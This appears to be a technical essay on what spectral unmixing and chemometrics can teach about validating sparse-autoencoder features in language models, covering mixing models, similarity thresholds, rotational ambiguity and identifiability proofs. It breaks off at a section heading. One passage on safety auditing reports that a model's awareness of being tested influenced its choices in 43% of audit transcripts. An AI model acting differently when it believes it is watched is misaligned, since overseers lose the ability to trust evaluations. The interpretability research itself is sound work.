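# Lessons from spectral unmixing for validating features in neural networks

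## Spectral unmixing and dictionary features: the shared problem

Spectral unmixing splits a measured spectrum into the spectra of the pure materials that produced it and the share of each. Geologists use it to map minerals from aircraft and satellites, and chemists use it to follow reactions whose compounds they cannot physically separate. The data is usually unlabelled, so the analyst has to work out both the components and their amounts from the mixtures alone.

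Researchers who study the internals of neural networks face a problem with almost the same algebra as spectral unmixing. For every token (a word or piece of a word) in its input, a language model computes a long vector of numbers at each layer, called the activation. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small additional network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. People can often name these directions, or features, such as one that is active on percent signs and another on adverbs of frequency. It is much harder to tell whether the model uses these features or whether they merely add up to the activation.

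Unmixing has the same difficulty and a longer history of dealing with it. *Image Processing and Machine Learning for Hyperspectral Unmixing* (Rasti, Zouaoui and colleagues, 2023) counts publications back to 1992, and remote sensing and chemistry have both developed routine checks on the components they recover. For now, how far those checks apply to SAEs has to be argued from the two models, because neither field appears to have made the comparison systematically.

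### The linear mixing model

A hyperspectral camera measures the light that each patch of ground reflects in a hundred or more narrow wavelength bands. The patches are large, so most of them hold more than one material. Plaza, Martín and colleagues (2011), in *Recent Developments in Endmember Extraction and Spectral Unmixing*, give the example of a pixel over vegetation that also takes in soil. The pure spectrum of one material is an endmember, and the fraction of the pixel that it accounts for is its abundance. With $r$ endmembers $\mathbf{e}_1, \dots, \mathbf{e}_r$ and abundances $a_1, \dots, a_r$, the standard model of a pixel $\mathbf{x}$ is

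$$\mathbf{x} = \sum_{k=1}^{r} a_k \mathbf{e}_k + \mathbf{n}, \qquad a_k \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{k=1}^{r} a_k = 1,$$

where $\mathbf{n}$ is noise. A pixel might be 20% water, 50% soil and 30% tree. The two constraints come from physics: no material can cover a negative area, and the areas must add up to the whole pixel.

The model is linear because it assumes that each ray of light meets only one material on its way to the sensor. This is reasonable for a field next to a wood, but it fails for finely mixed mineral grains, where light bounces among several materials before reaching the sensor. Rasti and colleagues point out that even where the model holds, an abundance is a relative area, not a percentage by mass.

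The constraints mean that, with three endmembers and no noise, every pixel lies inside a triangle whose corners are the endmembers. With more endmembers, the triangle becomes a simplex, its higher-dimensional counterpart. If the scene contains pure pixels, the corners are in the data and an algorithm can search for the extreme points. Otherwise, it must infer the corners from the pixels along the edges, and sometimes more than one triangle fits.

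Chemists apply the same idea to a whole table of measurements. Multivariate curve resolution uses the model $\mathbf{D} = \mathbf{C}\mathbf{S}^{T} + \mathbf{E}$. Each row of $\mathbf{D}$ is a spectrum, measured, for example, at one moment in a reaction. The columns of $\mathbf{C}$ hold each compound's concentration over time, the columns of $\mathbf{S}$ hold the pure spectra, and $\mathbf{E}$ is the residual. Air-quality researchers trace pollution to its sources with positive matrix factorization, which has the form $\mathbf{X} = \mathbf{G}\mathbf{F} + \mathbf{E}$ with no negative entries in $\mathbf{G}$ or $\mathbf{F}$. It minimises $Q = \sum_{ij} (e_{ij}/\sigma_{ij})^2$, so measurements with larger uncertainty $\sigma_{ij}$ count for less. Chemists call a recovered component, profile and amounts together, a factor.

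One form of unmixing is especially similar to an SAE. The analyst takes a library of measured spectra and looks for a small subset that explains each pixel, instead of estimating a few endmembers. Rasti and colleagues used libraries of 240 and 498 spectra with only 188 bands, so each library had more spectra than each pixel had measurements. Such a system has infinitely many solutions, and a penalty on the sum of the abundances (an L1 penalty) picks out a sparse one. Analysts often drop the sum-to-one rule because, when non-negative abundances must add up to one, the penalty is the same for every solution and can't favor a sparse one.

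### The sparse autoencoder

SAEs rest on the superposition hypothesis, according to which a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept a direction of its own, nearly at right angles to the others. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, stress that for large language models this is still a hypothesis. If it is right, an activation $\mathbf{h}$ is a sparse mixture, and an SAE tries to undo the mixing in two steps:

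$$\mathbf{z} = \sigma(\mathbf{W}_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{h}} = \mathbf{W}_{\text{dec}}\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}.$$

The encoder computes a coefficient for every dictionary feature, most of them zero, and the decoder adds up the columns of $\mathbf{W}_{\text{dec}}$, weighted by these coefficients. Training minimises $\|\mathbf{h} - \hat{\mathbf{h}}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|\mathbf{z}\|_1$, which trades accuracy against sparsity. Developers usually fix the decoder columns at unit length. Otherwise, training could lower the penalty by shrinking the coefficients and lengthening the columns to match, without making the coefficients any sparser.

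Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with dictionaries of 73,728 features on the 2,304-dimensional activations of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. The average number of features active at once, called L0, was between 80 and 320.

The variants in use differ mainly in how they decide which features are active:

- A ReLU SAE sets negative coefficients to zero and leaves the rest to the L1 penalty, which also shrinks the coefficients of features that are plainly present.
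- TopK keeps the $k$ largest coefficients for each input.
- BatchTopK spreads the same budget over a whole batch of inputs, so that a complicated input can use more features than a simple one.
- JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature and leaves coefficients above it untouched.
- Matryoshka SAEs nest small dictionaries inside larger ones and require each to reconstruct the activation without the features outside it.
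- Matching Pursuit SAEs choose features one at a time, each time taking the one that best fits what the earlier choices left unexplained. Unmixing researchers have used a close relative of this procedure with spectral libraries.

Ozkan, Kaya and Akar (2017), in *EndNet*, built a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to unmix hyperspectral images several years before anyone trained one on a large language model. They treated the decoder weights as endmembers and the hidden coefficients as abundances, kept only the two largest coefficients per pixel, and divided them by their sum so that the abundances summed to one. They also removed the bias terms. In a conventional autoencoder trained on an image of the University of Pavia, the bias had behaved like an extra endmember present in every pixel, although no real material is present in every pixel. SAEs for language models normally keep a decoder bias, which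 adds a constant component that belongs to no feature.

In late 2026, SAEs were one of several tools used in safety work. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Der, Kamath and Thompson called them "a valuable tool" and introduced a new variant. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) listed them among the trained methods for detecting and controlling a model's behaviour, but found that single neurons, which need no dictionary, steered models about as well as trained methods did. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) audited Claude Opus 4.6 before its release with a newer tool that translates activations into text, and checked its findings with other interpretability techniques. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026)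 described Anthropic's shift from decomposing whole models to watching for misaligned reasoning that a model does not write down and tracing the causes of bad behaviour. Important conclusions already depend on readings of a model's internals. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Anthropic's review of internal readouts linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice or action in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2. Those readouts may not be SAE features, but when an auditor does rely on a dictionary feature, one that corresponds to nothing in the model can produce a false alarm or a false reassurance.

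### The correspondence and its limits

| | Remote sensing | Chemistry | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| One measurement | Pixel | Sample, or one moment of a reaction | Activation at one token |
| Component | Endmember | Pure spectrum or source profile | Decoder direction |
| Amount | Abundance | Concentration or source contribution | Feature activation |
| Rules for the amounts | Non-negative, sum to one | Non-negative, sometimes with a fixed total | Normally non-negative, few at once |
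| Rules for the components | Reflectance between 0 and 1 | Non-negative | Unit length, entries of either sign |
| Typical number of components | 5 to 9 in the simulated scenes of Rasti and colleagues | A handful | 73,728 in the Gemma SAEs of Korznikov and colleagues |
| Pure reference | Minerals, soils and plants measured in the laboratory or field | Purchased or synthesised compounds | None |

The columns match well enough that much of the mathematics carries over. The settings differ, though, and that difference determines which checks can carry over too.

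The two problems differ most obviously in size. With five endmembers and 188 bands, the analyst has far more equations than unknowns once the endmembers are fixed. An SAE for Gemma-2-2B has to determine 73,728 coefficients from 2,304 numbers, and only the sparsity requirement narrows the choice. A geologist can also check whether every endmember in a scene resembles a mineral, but nobody can do that for a whole dictionary, so any check that depends on expert inspection must be automated or limited to a sample.

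Spectra and decoder directions also differ in their units. Each entry of a spectrum is the reflectance at a known wavelength, so a negative entry is wrong regardless of the rest of the fit. The entries of a decoder direction have no such meaning. Barez and colleagues explain that no operation singles out individual coordinates in the residual stream, the running total that a language model's layers read from and add to. One could rotate the whole space and adjust the weights to match without changing the computation. The size of a feature activation is also uninformative on its own, because it depends on how the developer scaled the decoder.

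SAE researchers also lack pure samples. A geologist can bring a rock back to the laboratory, but no known prompt produces an activation that contains only one feature. In unmixing, what counts as pure still depends on the task. Rasti and colleagues observe that a brick can serve as one endmember when the task is to find buildings, although it consists of clay, sand and other materials that someone else might want to separate. But once geologists have settled on a definition, they have a physical object to measure, which SAE researchers don't have for a dictionary feature.

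Researchers can test a feature in a neural network by subtracting its contribution from an activation, letting the network finish its computation and comparing the outputs. This is an advantage over spectral unmixing, where nobody can remove only the kaolinite from a hillside and photograph it again. Interventions on the network have to provide some of the checks on a decomposition that physical constraints provide in unmixing.

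### Scores for components, amounts and fits

Both fields compare components by direction and ignore length. SAE researchers report the cosine similarity of two vectors; remote sensing reports the angle itself, the spectral angle:

$$\theta(\mathbf{e}, \hat{\mathbf{e}}) = \arccos\left(\frac{\mathbf{e}\cdot\hat{\mathbf{e}}}{\|\mathbf{e}\|\,\|\hat{\mathbf{e}}\|}\right).$$

The spectral angle ignores the length of a spectrum, which is useful when a material lies partly in shadow, because dimming a spectrum evenly doesn't change its direction. However, it cannot separate two materials whose spectra differ only in brightness, and Rasti and colleagues warn against judging an unmixing method by the spectral angle alone.

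For the amounts, the usual score is the root-mean-square error (RMSE) between true and estimated abundances, over $r$ components and $n$ pixels:

$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{rn}\sum_{k=1}^{r}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(a_{ki} - \hat{a}_{ki})^2}.$$

An RMSE of 0.05 means that estimates are typically off by five percentage points of a pixel. Rasti and colleagues use a related score, the signal-to-reconstruction error in decibels, where 20 dB means that the error is a tenth the size of the abundances. Both scores require the true abundances, which are seldom known for real scenes. For SAEs, researchers can compute either score directly only on synthetic data, where they chose the coefficients.

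Explained variance needs no truth at all, which is surely part of its popularity:

$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|\mathbf{h} - \hat{\mathbf{h}}\|_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|\mathbf{h} - \mathbb{E}[\mathbf{h}]\|_2^2}.$$

The fraction of variance explained is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than the average activation. Chemists often report a similar quantity called lack of fit, the size of the residual as a percentage of the size of the data. Both measure how well the whole reconstruction matches the data, so a good score doesn't show that the individual components are correct. Korznikov and colleagues tested four SAE architectures on synthetic activations with known features that varied widely in frequency. Three of the four recovered only 7 to 9% of the features while explaining about 71% of the variance.

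Scoring components individually requires pairing them first, because methods return them in an arbitrary order. Feature 12 in one SAE may be feature 40,031 in another. The simplest approach matches each component to its nearest neighbour in the other set by cosine similarity and averages those similarities, but several components may share the same neighbour. The Hungarian algorithm, also known as Munkres', instead finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. Rasti and colleagues include it in their unmixing software, and Paulo and Belrose (2025) use it to compare SAEs in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. In Paulo and Belrose's experiments, the two approaches gave nearly the same result.

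Any two dictionaries can be paired feature by feature, even if they have nothing in common, so a pairing needs a standard for what counts as a match. Paulo and Belrose call a feature shared if matching by encoder vectors and matching by decoder vectors give it the same counterpart, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in both cases. The cosine condition is necessary because the two matchings can agree while both cosines stay moderate, as the theoretical analysis in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows. *FaithfulSAE* (2025) summarizes the result as a shared-feature ratio, the proportion of features whose match clears a threshold.

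The mean correlation coefficient drops the threshold and averages the similarity over all matched pairs. It was originally used in the statistics of source separation, where the similarity is the absolute correlation between true and recovered amounts. SAE studies often use the cosine between directions instead. Paulo and Belrose found that matched cosines fall into two clusters, one of close counterparts and one of poor ones. The average can therefore mislead, because a mean of 0.6 could come from such a mixture or from a dictionary in which every feature has a mediocre match.

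### What a cosine of 0.7 is worth

The SAE thresholds look alarmingly loose when converted to degrees. A cosine of 0.7 is an angle of 45.6 degrees, and 0.8, which Korznikov and colleagues use as their threshold for recovery, is 36.9 degrees. Even the 0.9 used in a synthetic experiment reviewed by Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, allows 25.8 degrees. By contrast, average endmember errors in two of the simulated scenes of Rasti and colleagues ranged from 0.45 to 9.68 degrees. The worst method's average error corresponds to a cosine of about 0.986, which would have passed all three SAE thresholds.

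SAE researchers are not simply being lax, because the significance of an angle depends on the angles that chance produces. The cosine between two random directions in $n$ dimensions averages zero, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n}$. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B, that is 1/48, or about 0.02. The closest of 73,728 random directions to a given feature would typically have a cosine of only about 0.09 with it. Real activations do not fill their space evenly, so unrelated learned features may be somewhat closer together than this, but a cosine of 0.7 is still far higher than chance would produce.

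Spectra occupy a much narrower range of directions. Their entries are never negative, so no two spectra can be more than 90 degrees apart, and in practice they are far closer. Two spectra filled with independent random numbers between 0 and 1 have a cosine near 0.75, which would count as a match under Paulo and Belrose's rule even though the spectra are unrelated. Real spectra are also smooth, which leaves them fewer ways to differ. For two of their scenes, Rasti and colleagues chose library spectra at least 4.44 degrees apart, so two different materials could have a cosine of 0.997. With that spacing, an estimate that is off by 0.45 degrees identifies the material, but one that is off by 9.68 degrees may not, because the error is more than twice the minimum spacing.

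So the stricter threshold in remote sensing reflects a more crowded space, and copying it into SAE research would make little sense. But SAE researchers could adopt the habit of judging an error against the distance to the nearest alternative, which for an SAE would be the angle between a feature and its closest neighbour in the same dictionary. Paulo and Belrose, and Korznikov and colleagues, instead apply one fixed threshold to all features, whether a feature has no close neighbours or a dozen near-copies.

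Ruling out chance does not establish that two features are the same. A cosine just above 0.7 is good evidence that two SAEs have found related features, but weak evidence that those features are identical. At a cosine of 0.7, slightly more than half of a direction's squared length lies outside the direction it is matched to, and at 0.8, 36% still does. A researcher who steered a model with a direction 45.6 degrees from the true one, which is a cosine of 0.7, would push it about as far perpendicular to the true direction as along it. The written explanations that Paulo and Belrose generated for matched features are somewhat more reassuring. In a pair with a cosine of 0.75, both features responded to percent signs; in a pair at 0.44, one responded to abbreviated references in legal citations and the other to punctuation marks. Paulo and Belrose selected these pairs by how well the explanations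 scored, and below 0.7 they deliberately looked for pairs with one good explanation and one poor one, so the contrast is sharper than a random sample would show.

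## Check whether the data can determine the components at all

When an analyst's components fit the data well, different components would often fit just as well. Infinitely many sets of components can reproduce the same measurements and satisfy the same constraints, and an analyst can't use explained variance to choose among them. Chemists call this rotational ambiguity. Its opposite is identifiability, which means that the data and the assumptions permit only one answer, up to the order and scale of the components. When two training runs of an SAE on the same data return different features, rotational ambiguity is one possible cause.

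### Different components with the same fit

Take the chemist's model without noise, with the amounts in $\mathbf{C}$ and the spectra in $\mathbf{S}$. Choose any invertible square matrix $\mathbf{T}$ with one row per component. Since $\mathbf{T}\mathbf{T}^{-1}$ is the identity, inserting it between the two factors leaves the product unchanged:

$$\mathbf{D} = \mathbf{C}\mathbf{S}^{T} = (\mathbf{C}\mathbf{T})(\mathbf{T}^{-1}\mathbf{S}^{T}).$$

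The brackets now hold new amounts and new spectra. If $\mathbf{T}$ only reorders or rescales the components, the new answer means the same as the old one. Any other $\mathbf{T}$ blends the spectra, so the new components describe different materials, and only the constraints can exclude it. ("Rotational" is a loose name, because $\mathbf{T}$ may also stretch and shear.) Tauler (2001), in *Calculation of maximum and minimum band boundaries of feasible solutions*, points out that the most common constraints, non-negativity together with a fixed total or a fixed spectrum length, are too weak to leave a single answer.

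A small example shows how much room they leave. Two materials, A and B, reflect (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) in two wavelength bands, and no sample holds more than 80% of either. The sample richest in A has the spectrum

$$0.8\,(0.9,\ 0.1) + 0.2\,(0.1,\ 0.9) = (0.74,\ 0.26).$$

The sample richest in B is its mirror image, (0.26, 0.74), and all the others lie on the straight line between these two.

The analyst sees only the samples. Because abundances sum to one, both endmembers must lie on the same line, with every sample between them. Spectra cannot be negative, so the endmember for A can be anywhere from (0.74, 0.26) to (1, 0), and the endmember for B anywhere from (0.26, 0.74) to (0, 1). If the analyst puts them at $(u, 1-u)$ and $(v, 1-v)$, the abundance of A in the richest sample comes out as

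$$a = \frac{0.74 - v}{u - v}.$$

With $u = 0.74$, the sample is 100% A. With $u = 1$ and $v = 0.26$, it is $0.48/0.74$, or about 65%. Every value in between also fits with zero error, including the true 80%, and nothing in the data marks that one out. The 65% answer corresponds to

$$\mathbf{T}^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.125 & -0.125 \\ 0.2 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix},$$

which turns A's spectrum into (1, 0) by subtracting a little of B from it, and turns B's into (0.26, 0.74) by mixing in some A.

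The wrong spectra score well on the usual measure, the angle to the true spectrum. The spectrum (0.74, 0.26) is only 13 degrees from the true spectrum of A, a cosine of 0.974, but using it gives an abundance that is wrong by 20 percentage points. Collecting more samples would help only if some were purer than the existing ones.

### Conditions that leave one answer

The simplest remedy is to have a pure sample of each material, because the most extreme samples are then the endmembers. Pure samples do not rule out the alternatives by themselves, since two endmembers placed further apart would still enclose the data. Remote sensing researchers call the assumption that the data include these samples the pure-pixel assumption, and mathematicians call it separability.

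A weaker condition is enough if the analyst uses the minimum-volume criterion, which selects the smallest simplex that encloses the data. Barbarino, Gillis and Saha (2025), in *Robustness of Minimum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization under an Expanded Sufficiently Scattered Condition*, explain when this simplex is the true one. With three materials, the possible abundances form a triangle, and the samples are sufficiently scattered if the shape they span contains the largest circle that fits inside the triangle. The circle touches all three sides, so some samples must lie on each side, and a sample on a side lacks one of the materials.

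With only two materials, the triangle becomes a line segment, and the condition again requires pure samples. A minimum-volume fit would therefore identify the 80% sample above as pure A. With three materials, if the data include 80/20 and 20/80 mixtures of every pair, the six points enclose the circle and the smallest triangle has the correct corners, even though no sample is more than 80% pure. This works whenever the larger share in each mixture exceeds two-thirds.

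Barbarino and colleagues note that, however small the noise, some data sets meet the basic condition and still have a minimum-volume solution far from the truth. They prove that a stricter version of the condition, in which the samples surround a larger ball, bounds the error. This bound grows with the square root of the noise in general, and in proportion to the noise when the samples are nearly pure.

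Chemists can also use selective wavelengths, at which only one compound absorbs. If the analyst knew that A reflected only in band 1 and B only in band 2, each spectrum would have a zero in a known place, and only one pair of endmembers on the line has both zeros. A period when only one compound is present helps in the same way. According to Tauler, such knowledge narrows the range of answers far more than non-negativity does and can reduce it to a single solution, but analysts seldom know that a contribution is exactly zero. Tauler therefore recommends requiring the contribution to stay below a small threshold.

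### How chemists report what remains

When no condition guarantees a unique answer, chemists compute the whole range of possible answers. They map this range as the area of feasible solutions, in which each point represents a profile that belongs to at least one admissible factorisation. The area has one fewer dimension than there are components, so it is a pair of intervals for two components and a set of regions in a plane for three. Chiappini, Pinto and colleagues observe in *Multivariate curve resolution-alternating least-squares and second-order advantage in first-order calibration* that most algorithms for computing it handle at most three components.

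For more components, chemists compute bands. Tauler's method, now called MCR-BANDS, starts from one solution and looks for the $\mathbf{T}$ that makes component $k$ account for as much of the signal as the constraints allow, and then for the one that makes it account for as little:

$$f_k(\mathbf{T}) = \frac{\|\mathbf{c}_k\mathbf{s}_k^{T}\|}{\|\mathbf{C}\mathbf{S}^{T}\|}.$$

With $N$ components this takes $2N$ searches, each over the $N^2$ entries of $\mathbf{T}$. A later method, N-BANDS, uses a simpler quantity that is less affected by noise, and its sensor-wise version finds the highest and lowest possible value of each entry in a profile. Andersons, Olivieri and colleagues prove in *How does sensor-wise N-BANDS relate to the of area of feasible solutions?* that these extremes lie on the edge of the feasible area, but they warn that a profile can lie between the extremes at every entry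 without being feasible.

The worked example includes a simple case of this. The abundance of A ranges from 65% to 100% in the sample richest in A, and from 0% to 35% in the sample richest in B. But an abundance of 65% in the first sample requires an endmember for B at (0.26, 0.74), which forces the abundance of A in the second sample to zero. No solution therefore combines 65% in the first sample with 35% in the second.

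The range can also differ greatly between components, and between the spectrum and the amounts of one component. In an acid–base titration from *A chemometric study in the area of feasible solution*, two of the three components have nearly fixed spectra. The third has a series of possible spectra but only one possible concentration profile. Calling the whole decomposition "ambiguous" or "unique" would hide these differences.

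The width of a band also gives an error bar. *Chromatographic Applications in the Multi-Way Calibration Field* puts the uncertainty due to rotational ambiguity between the width divided by $\sqrt{12}$ and the width divided by $\sqrt{3}$. If the truth could be anywhere in the range, the lower figure is the typical error from reporting the middle, and the higher figure is the typical error from reporting one end. For the 35-point range in the example, the uncertainty is 10 to 20 percentage points.

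Many published results lack such an analysis. In *Hazards of using multivariate curve resolution for processing first-order spectral data*, Olivieri examined near-infrared, ultraviolet–visible and fluorescence measurements that consist of one spectrum per sample. The concentrations were unique when the compounds' spectra overlapped little, but too ambiguous to be reliable when they overlapped heavily. Substances missing from the calibration samples made the ambiguity worse.

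A method can predict accurately even when the components remain ambiguous. Chiappini and colleagues describe earlier two-component systems that were substantially ambiguous, but the method still predicted the analyte's concentration well when the analyte had a selective region and the algorithm started from a profile taken there. The good starting point led the algorithm to the right answer within a wide range of possible solutions. For SAEs, this means that neither good downstream performance nor agreement between runs from similar starting points can show that the solution is unique.

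When measurements are noisy, the range also depends on how much misfit the analyst accepts. In *Handling experimental data in FACPACK* (2026), Sawall, Kubis and colleagues analysed 208 infrared spectra of a rhodium catalyst with three absorbing compounds. The signal was much stronger than the noise, yet under strict non-negativity the feasible area was empty, so even the correct answer was ruled out. They had to allow negative entries of up to about 1% of the peak in the concentrations and 0.1% in the spectra. They propose estimating such tolerances from the noise, but in one of their examples the estimate was too strict and they had to raise it by hand. The range is therefore hard to interpret unless the analyst states the tolerance.

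### Whether sparsity can replace pure samples

The equation with $\mathbf{T}$ also applies to SAEs, with decoder directions in place of spectra, but some of the chemists' remedies do not. Barbarino and colleagues assume linearly independent endmembers, and 73,728 directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B cannot be independent. The coordinates of the residual stream are arbitrary, so none of them correspond to selective wavelengths. The remaining remedy is sparsity, which excludes most choices of $\mathbf{T}$ because a typical one would turn 80 active features into thousands. Whether sparsity excludes every wrong choice depends on how the features combine.

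Sparsity can determine the components even if no sample contains only one of them. Suppose that some inputs contain only the features "French" and "question", in varying proportions. Their activations span a plane that contains both features' directions, but the plane alone isn't enough to identify them. Inputs that contain only "French" and "recipe" span another plane. The two planes meet in a line, which is the direction for "French".

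Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, prove that activations can determine the features under three assumptions. Every activation must be an exact mixture of at most $K$ out of $M$ true features, no combination of up to $2K$ feature directions can come close to cancelling, and the inputs must cover every combination of $K$ features. Any dictionary of the same size and sparsity that reproduces the activations exactly is then the true one. No dictionary can reproduce them exactly with fewer than $K$ active features per input, and a dictionary with fewer than $M$ features would need at least $2K$.

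The theorem's assumptions are hard to meet. With 73,728 features and 80 active at once, there are more than $10^{270}$ combinations, so no data set could contain them all, although the theorem does not show that all are necessary. The theorem also does not rule out larger dictionaries that are equally sparse, and nobody knows $M$ for a real model. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not show that true features exist.

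A second theorem of theirs allows for error and for dictionaries that are too small. It guarantees approximate recovery of a feature if its frequency exceeds a constant multiple of the combined frequency of all the features too rare to fit in the dictionary. Each feature in a pair must also sometimes appear without the other. If frequencies fall off as the inverse square of a feature's rank, the number of features guaranteed to be recovered grows only as the square root of the dictionary size. They recovered many more features in their simulations.

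Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, settle for approximate uniqueness. They call a set of features $\varepsilon$-identifiable if every rival decomposition of the same data either contains each feature or splits it into pieces that add up to it, with a cosine of at least $1-\varepsilon$. They prove that $\varepsilon$ approaches zero as the number of features $n$ grows, provided that the true decomposition and its rivals all meet these conditions:

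- Each input contains at most a small, fixed number of features.
- A feature that is present has a substantial strength on average.
- The directions are nearly orthogonal.
- No feature appears in more than a tiny share of another feature's inputs, far below $1/\sqrt{n}$.

Co-occurrence is the hardest condition to meet. In a synthetic test with 256 features in 48 dimensions, where the limit of $1/\sqrt{n}$ is 6.25%, recovery by the SAE of Chen and colleagues fell sharply as co-occurrence approached that level. For 73,728 features the limit would be 0.37%. At an L0 of 320, the average feature in a dictionary of that size is active on 0.43% of tokens, so even independent features would typically co-occur by chance more often than the theorem's limit. The limit was derived for very large $n$ and may be stricter than a particular data set needs, but the theorem's guarantee does not cover an SAE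 of this kind.

In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) asks which features a small adjustment could not improve under the training objective. Roughly, while one feature is off, the others must still vary over their full range. Independent sparse features meet this requirement. So do features that each appear alone at least once, as pure pixels do, if their directions are orthogonal or each is off at least half the time. Pure samples are therefore one of several ways to stabilise a dictionary. Dorrell found that real SAEs meet the conditions on their training data but fail them increasingly on less similar data. Checking these conditions is a useful test of whether training reached an optimum, but a wrong dictionary can also be optimal.

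Even when the dictionary is known, the data may not determine the coefficients. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) gives the classical condition: if every set of $2m$ directions is linearly independent, each activation has at most one code with $m$ or fewer active features. In 2,304 dimensions, the condition could in principle hold for up to 1,152 active features, far more than SAEs use, but checking it for a given dictionary is computationally intractable.

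*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the activation does not determine the coefficients. Three directions lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart, with true coefficients of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. Equal amounts of the three cancel, so coefficients of 0.4, 0.2 and 0 produce exactly the same activation. The SAE, whose encoder is the transpose of its decoder, returns 0.3, 0 and 0. Some of this error comes from the weak encoder, but even a perfect encoder could not have distinguished the true coefficients from the sparser ones. A rule fixing the sum of the coefficients, like the one for abundances, would have distinguished them.

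Cui and colleagues prove that their SAE recovers the true features uniquely when the features are extremely sparse and no two directions are less than 90 degrees apart. In that limit, almost every input with any feature has only one, so the proof depends on pure samples. SAEs with 80 to 320 active features are far from that limit. The theorem of Peng and colleagues shows that such extreme sparsity isn't necessary in principle, but it applies to the best possible dictionary, not the one a particular encoder learns.

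*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proves that the dictionary and the coefficients are both nearly unique under more practical conditions. The error must be small, the directions active in any two inputs must be close to orthogonal, and every feature must have some chance of being the only one that two random inputs share. This last condition makes the planes meet in a line.

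Nelson and colleagues then tried to build SAEs that satisfy the theory. On synthetic data with independent features, two runs of an SAE with an ordinary one-step encoder found nearly the same directions, with an average cosine of 0.93, but the sets of features active on a given input overlapped by only 49%. An encoder that refined its answer in five steps raised these figures to 0.999 and 99.7%. On activations from Pythia-160M, a small language model, the same change reduced the reconstruction error but also lowered the average cosine from 0.86 to 0.80 and the overlap from 53% to 38%. They blame optimisation, but real activations may also violate the theory's assumptions, and the results don't separate the two explanations.

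### A feasible band for a dictionary feature

The planes fail to isolate a feature that never appears without a particular companion. Every input about dogs is also about animals, so any two inputs that share "dog" share "animal" as well. Peng and colleagues write out the resulting freedom. If $\mathbf{a}$ is the direction for "animal", $\mathbf{d}$ the direction for "dog", and $z_a$ and $z_d$ are their coefficients, then for any number $\lambda$

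$$z_a\mathbf{a} + z_d\mathbf{d} = (z_a + \lambda z_d)\,\mathbf{a} + z_d\,(\mathbf{d} - \lambda\mathbf{a}).$$

This is rotational ambiguity in its original form, with a $\mathbf{T}$ that involves only two components. Suppose that the two directions are orthogonal and that both coefficients equal 1 whenever the input mentions a dog. These three dictionaries then reproduce every activation exactly:

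| Dictionary | Direction for "dog" | Coefficients on a dog input ("animal", "dog") | Active features | Sum of coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, $\lambda = 0$ | $\mathbf{d}$ | 1 and 1 | 2 | 2 |
| $\lambda = 1$ | $(\mathbf{d}-\mathbf{a})/\sqrt{2}$ | 2 and 1.41 | 2 | 3.41 |
| $\lambda = -1$ | $(\mathbf{d}+\mathbf{a})/\sqrt{2}$ | 0 and 1.41 | 1 | 1.41 |

The two false directions for "dog" are each 45 degrees from the true one and 90 degrees from each other. Each has a cosine of 0.707 with the true direction, so both would just pass Paulo and Belrose's threshold of 0.7.

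Optimizing for sparsity gives the wrong dictionary here. Setting $\lambda$ to $-1$ gives fewer active features and a smaller L1 penalty than the true dictionary, but it turns "animal" into "animal, unless it is a dog". Dorrell concludes more generally that no feature in an optimal dictionary is active only when another feature is active. Minimizing volume led to a similar error, with the 80% sample treated as pure. Each criterion selects one end of the feasible range, so it is correct only if the true answer lies there.

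This case is probably common. In an SAE with 131,072 features, trained on the outputs of a Google embedding model, Peng and colleagues found 114,762 pairs in which one feature behaved as the parent of another. They also prove that a large enough dictionary can recover which inputs activate the parent and the child if the strengths of the two vary enough, but the proof does not cover the child's direction. Similarly, the titration data allowed only one concentration profile but many possible spectra.

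By analogy with chemistry, the feasible band of a dictionary feature would be the set of directions it could take while reconstruction error and sparsity stay within stated tolerances. Nobody appears to have computed one for an SAE. Applying MCR-BANDS to all 73,728 features would take 147,456 searches, each over 5.4 billion entries of $\mathbf{T}$. These searches would still miss some alternatives, because an overcomplete dictionary also allows different coefficients for the same directions.

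For a parent and child, however, a researcher would need little more than recorded coefficients to calculate a partial band. The parent's new coefficient, $z_a + \lambda z_d$, must not become negative, so the lowest possible $\lambda$ is minus the smallest ratio $z_a/z_d$ among inputs where the child is active. The upper limit is the largest $\lambda$ for which the sum of the coefficients grows by no more than the researcher will accept. The calculation would miss pairs that the SAE has already merged, because in those pairs the parent is inactive whenever the child is active.

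The researcher would also have to choose a tolerance for the error, and the lesson from the rhodium spectra matters more here. The standard SAEs that Nelson and colleagues trained on Pythia-160M left about 17% of the squared length of the activations unexplained. If the researcher accepts every dictionary with a comparable error, the band could be far wider than the exact algebra suggests. A researcher who found a wide band for "dog" could still use the feature to find text about dogs, but would have little reason to trust its direction for steering the model.

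## Decide how many components there are and whether each is a single vector

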